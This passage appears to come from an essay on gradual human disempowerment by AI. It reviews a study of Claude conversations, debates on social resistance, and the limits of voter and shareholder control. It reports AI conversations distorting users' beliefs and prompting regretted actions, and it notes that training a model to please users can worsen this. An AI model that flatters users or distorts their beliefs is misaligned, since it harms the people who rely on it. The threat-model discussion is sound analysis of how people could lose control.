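AI could also help people oversee a government, for example by reading every public contract and flagging the ones that officials should explain. Another proposal is conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if the government adopts a policy, and get their money back if it doesn't. An assembly deciding whether to automate a port could use the prices to see what informed traders expect to happen if it does.

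The other side could use these tools too. The landlord could buy a better delegate than the tenants can afford, or the company that supplies the tenants' delegates might also work for landlords. And a delegate is useful only if its user still knows what he or she wants. There is now some evidence on how people behave when they let an AI model think or act for them.

### What people already hand over

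In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version then rated the rest on three scales, each with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe: how much the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, how much the user was handing over moral judgments, and how much the user was handing over personal decisions and actions. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

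Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those on software.

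Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both rates are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice never go back to say so.

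In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, except when they visibly regretted what they had done. Training a model only to please users in the short term could therefore make the problem worse, just as ranking a feed by engagement can promote posts that readers say they don't want.

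The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability. The scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet that standard in all but severe cases. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

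More importantly, the study measures what happens to individuals, so it can't show whether governments or companies are becoming less answerable to people. A person could use Claude wisely and still live in a state that ignores him. The results matter for handover mainly as a warning about delegates and human review, since some people already accept a machine's judgment about their own lives without much thought.

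### Whether society would stand by

People who see themselves losing influence may fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would reduce it. Workers have often organized against new machines. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

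Resistance might begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. With AI, the expectation could instead prevent what people fear. His term "social singularity" refers to the point when anticipation of a breakthrough disrupts society enough to redirect AI development. In 2026, employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development, and many voters said AI had influenced their midterm vote, which gives his idea some support.

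Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging, since the machine-breakers lost and the machines spread. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often brief. He also does not claim that resistance to AI would succeed. A government might suppress an uprising and entrench itself for decades, and he accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment.

He also somewhat understates what the original argument says about resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and states to use AI to predict and stop unrest, so the dispute is largely about timing. Strikes and tax revolts work while employers need people's labor and governments need their taxes. Unrest soon after the first mass layoffs could change a country's course. Jedlička suggests a revolt might also come after a long period of gradual change, but by then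 the people revolting would have much less labor and tax money to withhold.

His point about differences between countries is stronger. He expects the European Union's worker protections, China's party control and America's looser rules to produce different outcomes, which would make it less likely that people lose influence everywhere at once. Competition would still put pressure on the more cautious countries, but a country can stay poorer than its neighbors for a long time without losing its independence.

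### Control by voters and owners

Voters could also secure their control of institutions in law while they still have bargaining power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments are usually reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. This suggests that people can keep political influence after the economy stops needing their labor. But pensioners also have the support of workers, most of whom have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. Votes also matter only if officials, police and soldiers carry out the result, so a law that kept people in those jobs would protect voters more than one that kept people in factory jobs.

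Owners also have legal power, since shareholders can replace a company's directors no matter how much of its work is done by machines. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that owning capital is not enough to keep power when an economy grows very quickly. English landowners were powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. If a landowner's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, her share of the economy falls by nine-tenths in 15 years.

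Modern investors can avoid this by buying a fund that holds shares in most large companies, including the AI companies. Their wealth would then roughly keep pace, but they would still struggle to supervise machines that decide too quickly for people to follow. They would notice if a company lost money, but might miss harmful decisions that made a profit. Ownership therefore seems more likely to leave a small group of people in charge than to leave nobody in charge. That would not help the majority, who own few shares, unless a public fund held shares on their behalf and let them vote on how the fund uses them.

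Two claims withstand these objections: institutions serve people partly because they need them, and AI will exploit incentives that are already bad. The research on feeds and pricing software supports the second claim. The claim that people's influence must shrink once institutions stop needing them is too strong, because law can preserve some of that influence, although nobody knows for how long. Problems spread between systems, but resistance spreads too, as when angry voters restrain companies.

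The final premise, that people would probably lose control altogether, is the weakest. The loss would be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, only if every country's defenses and every later attempt to regain control failed. The danger is greatest in countries that automate their police and armies while a few people own most of the machines.
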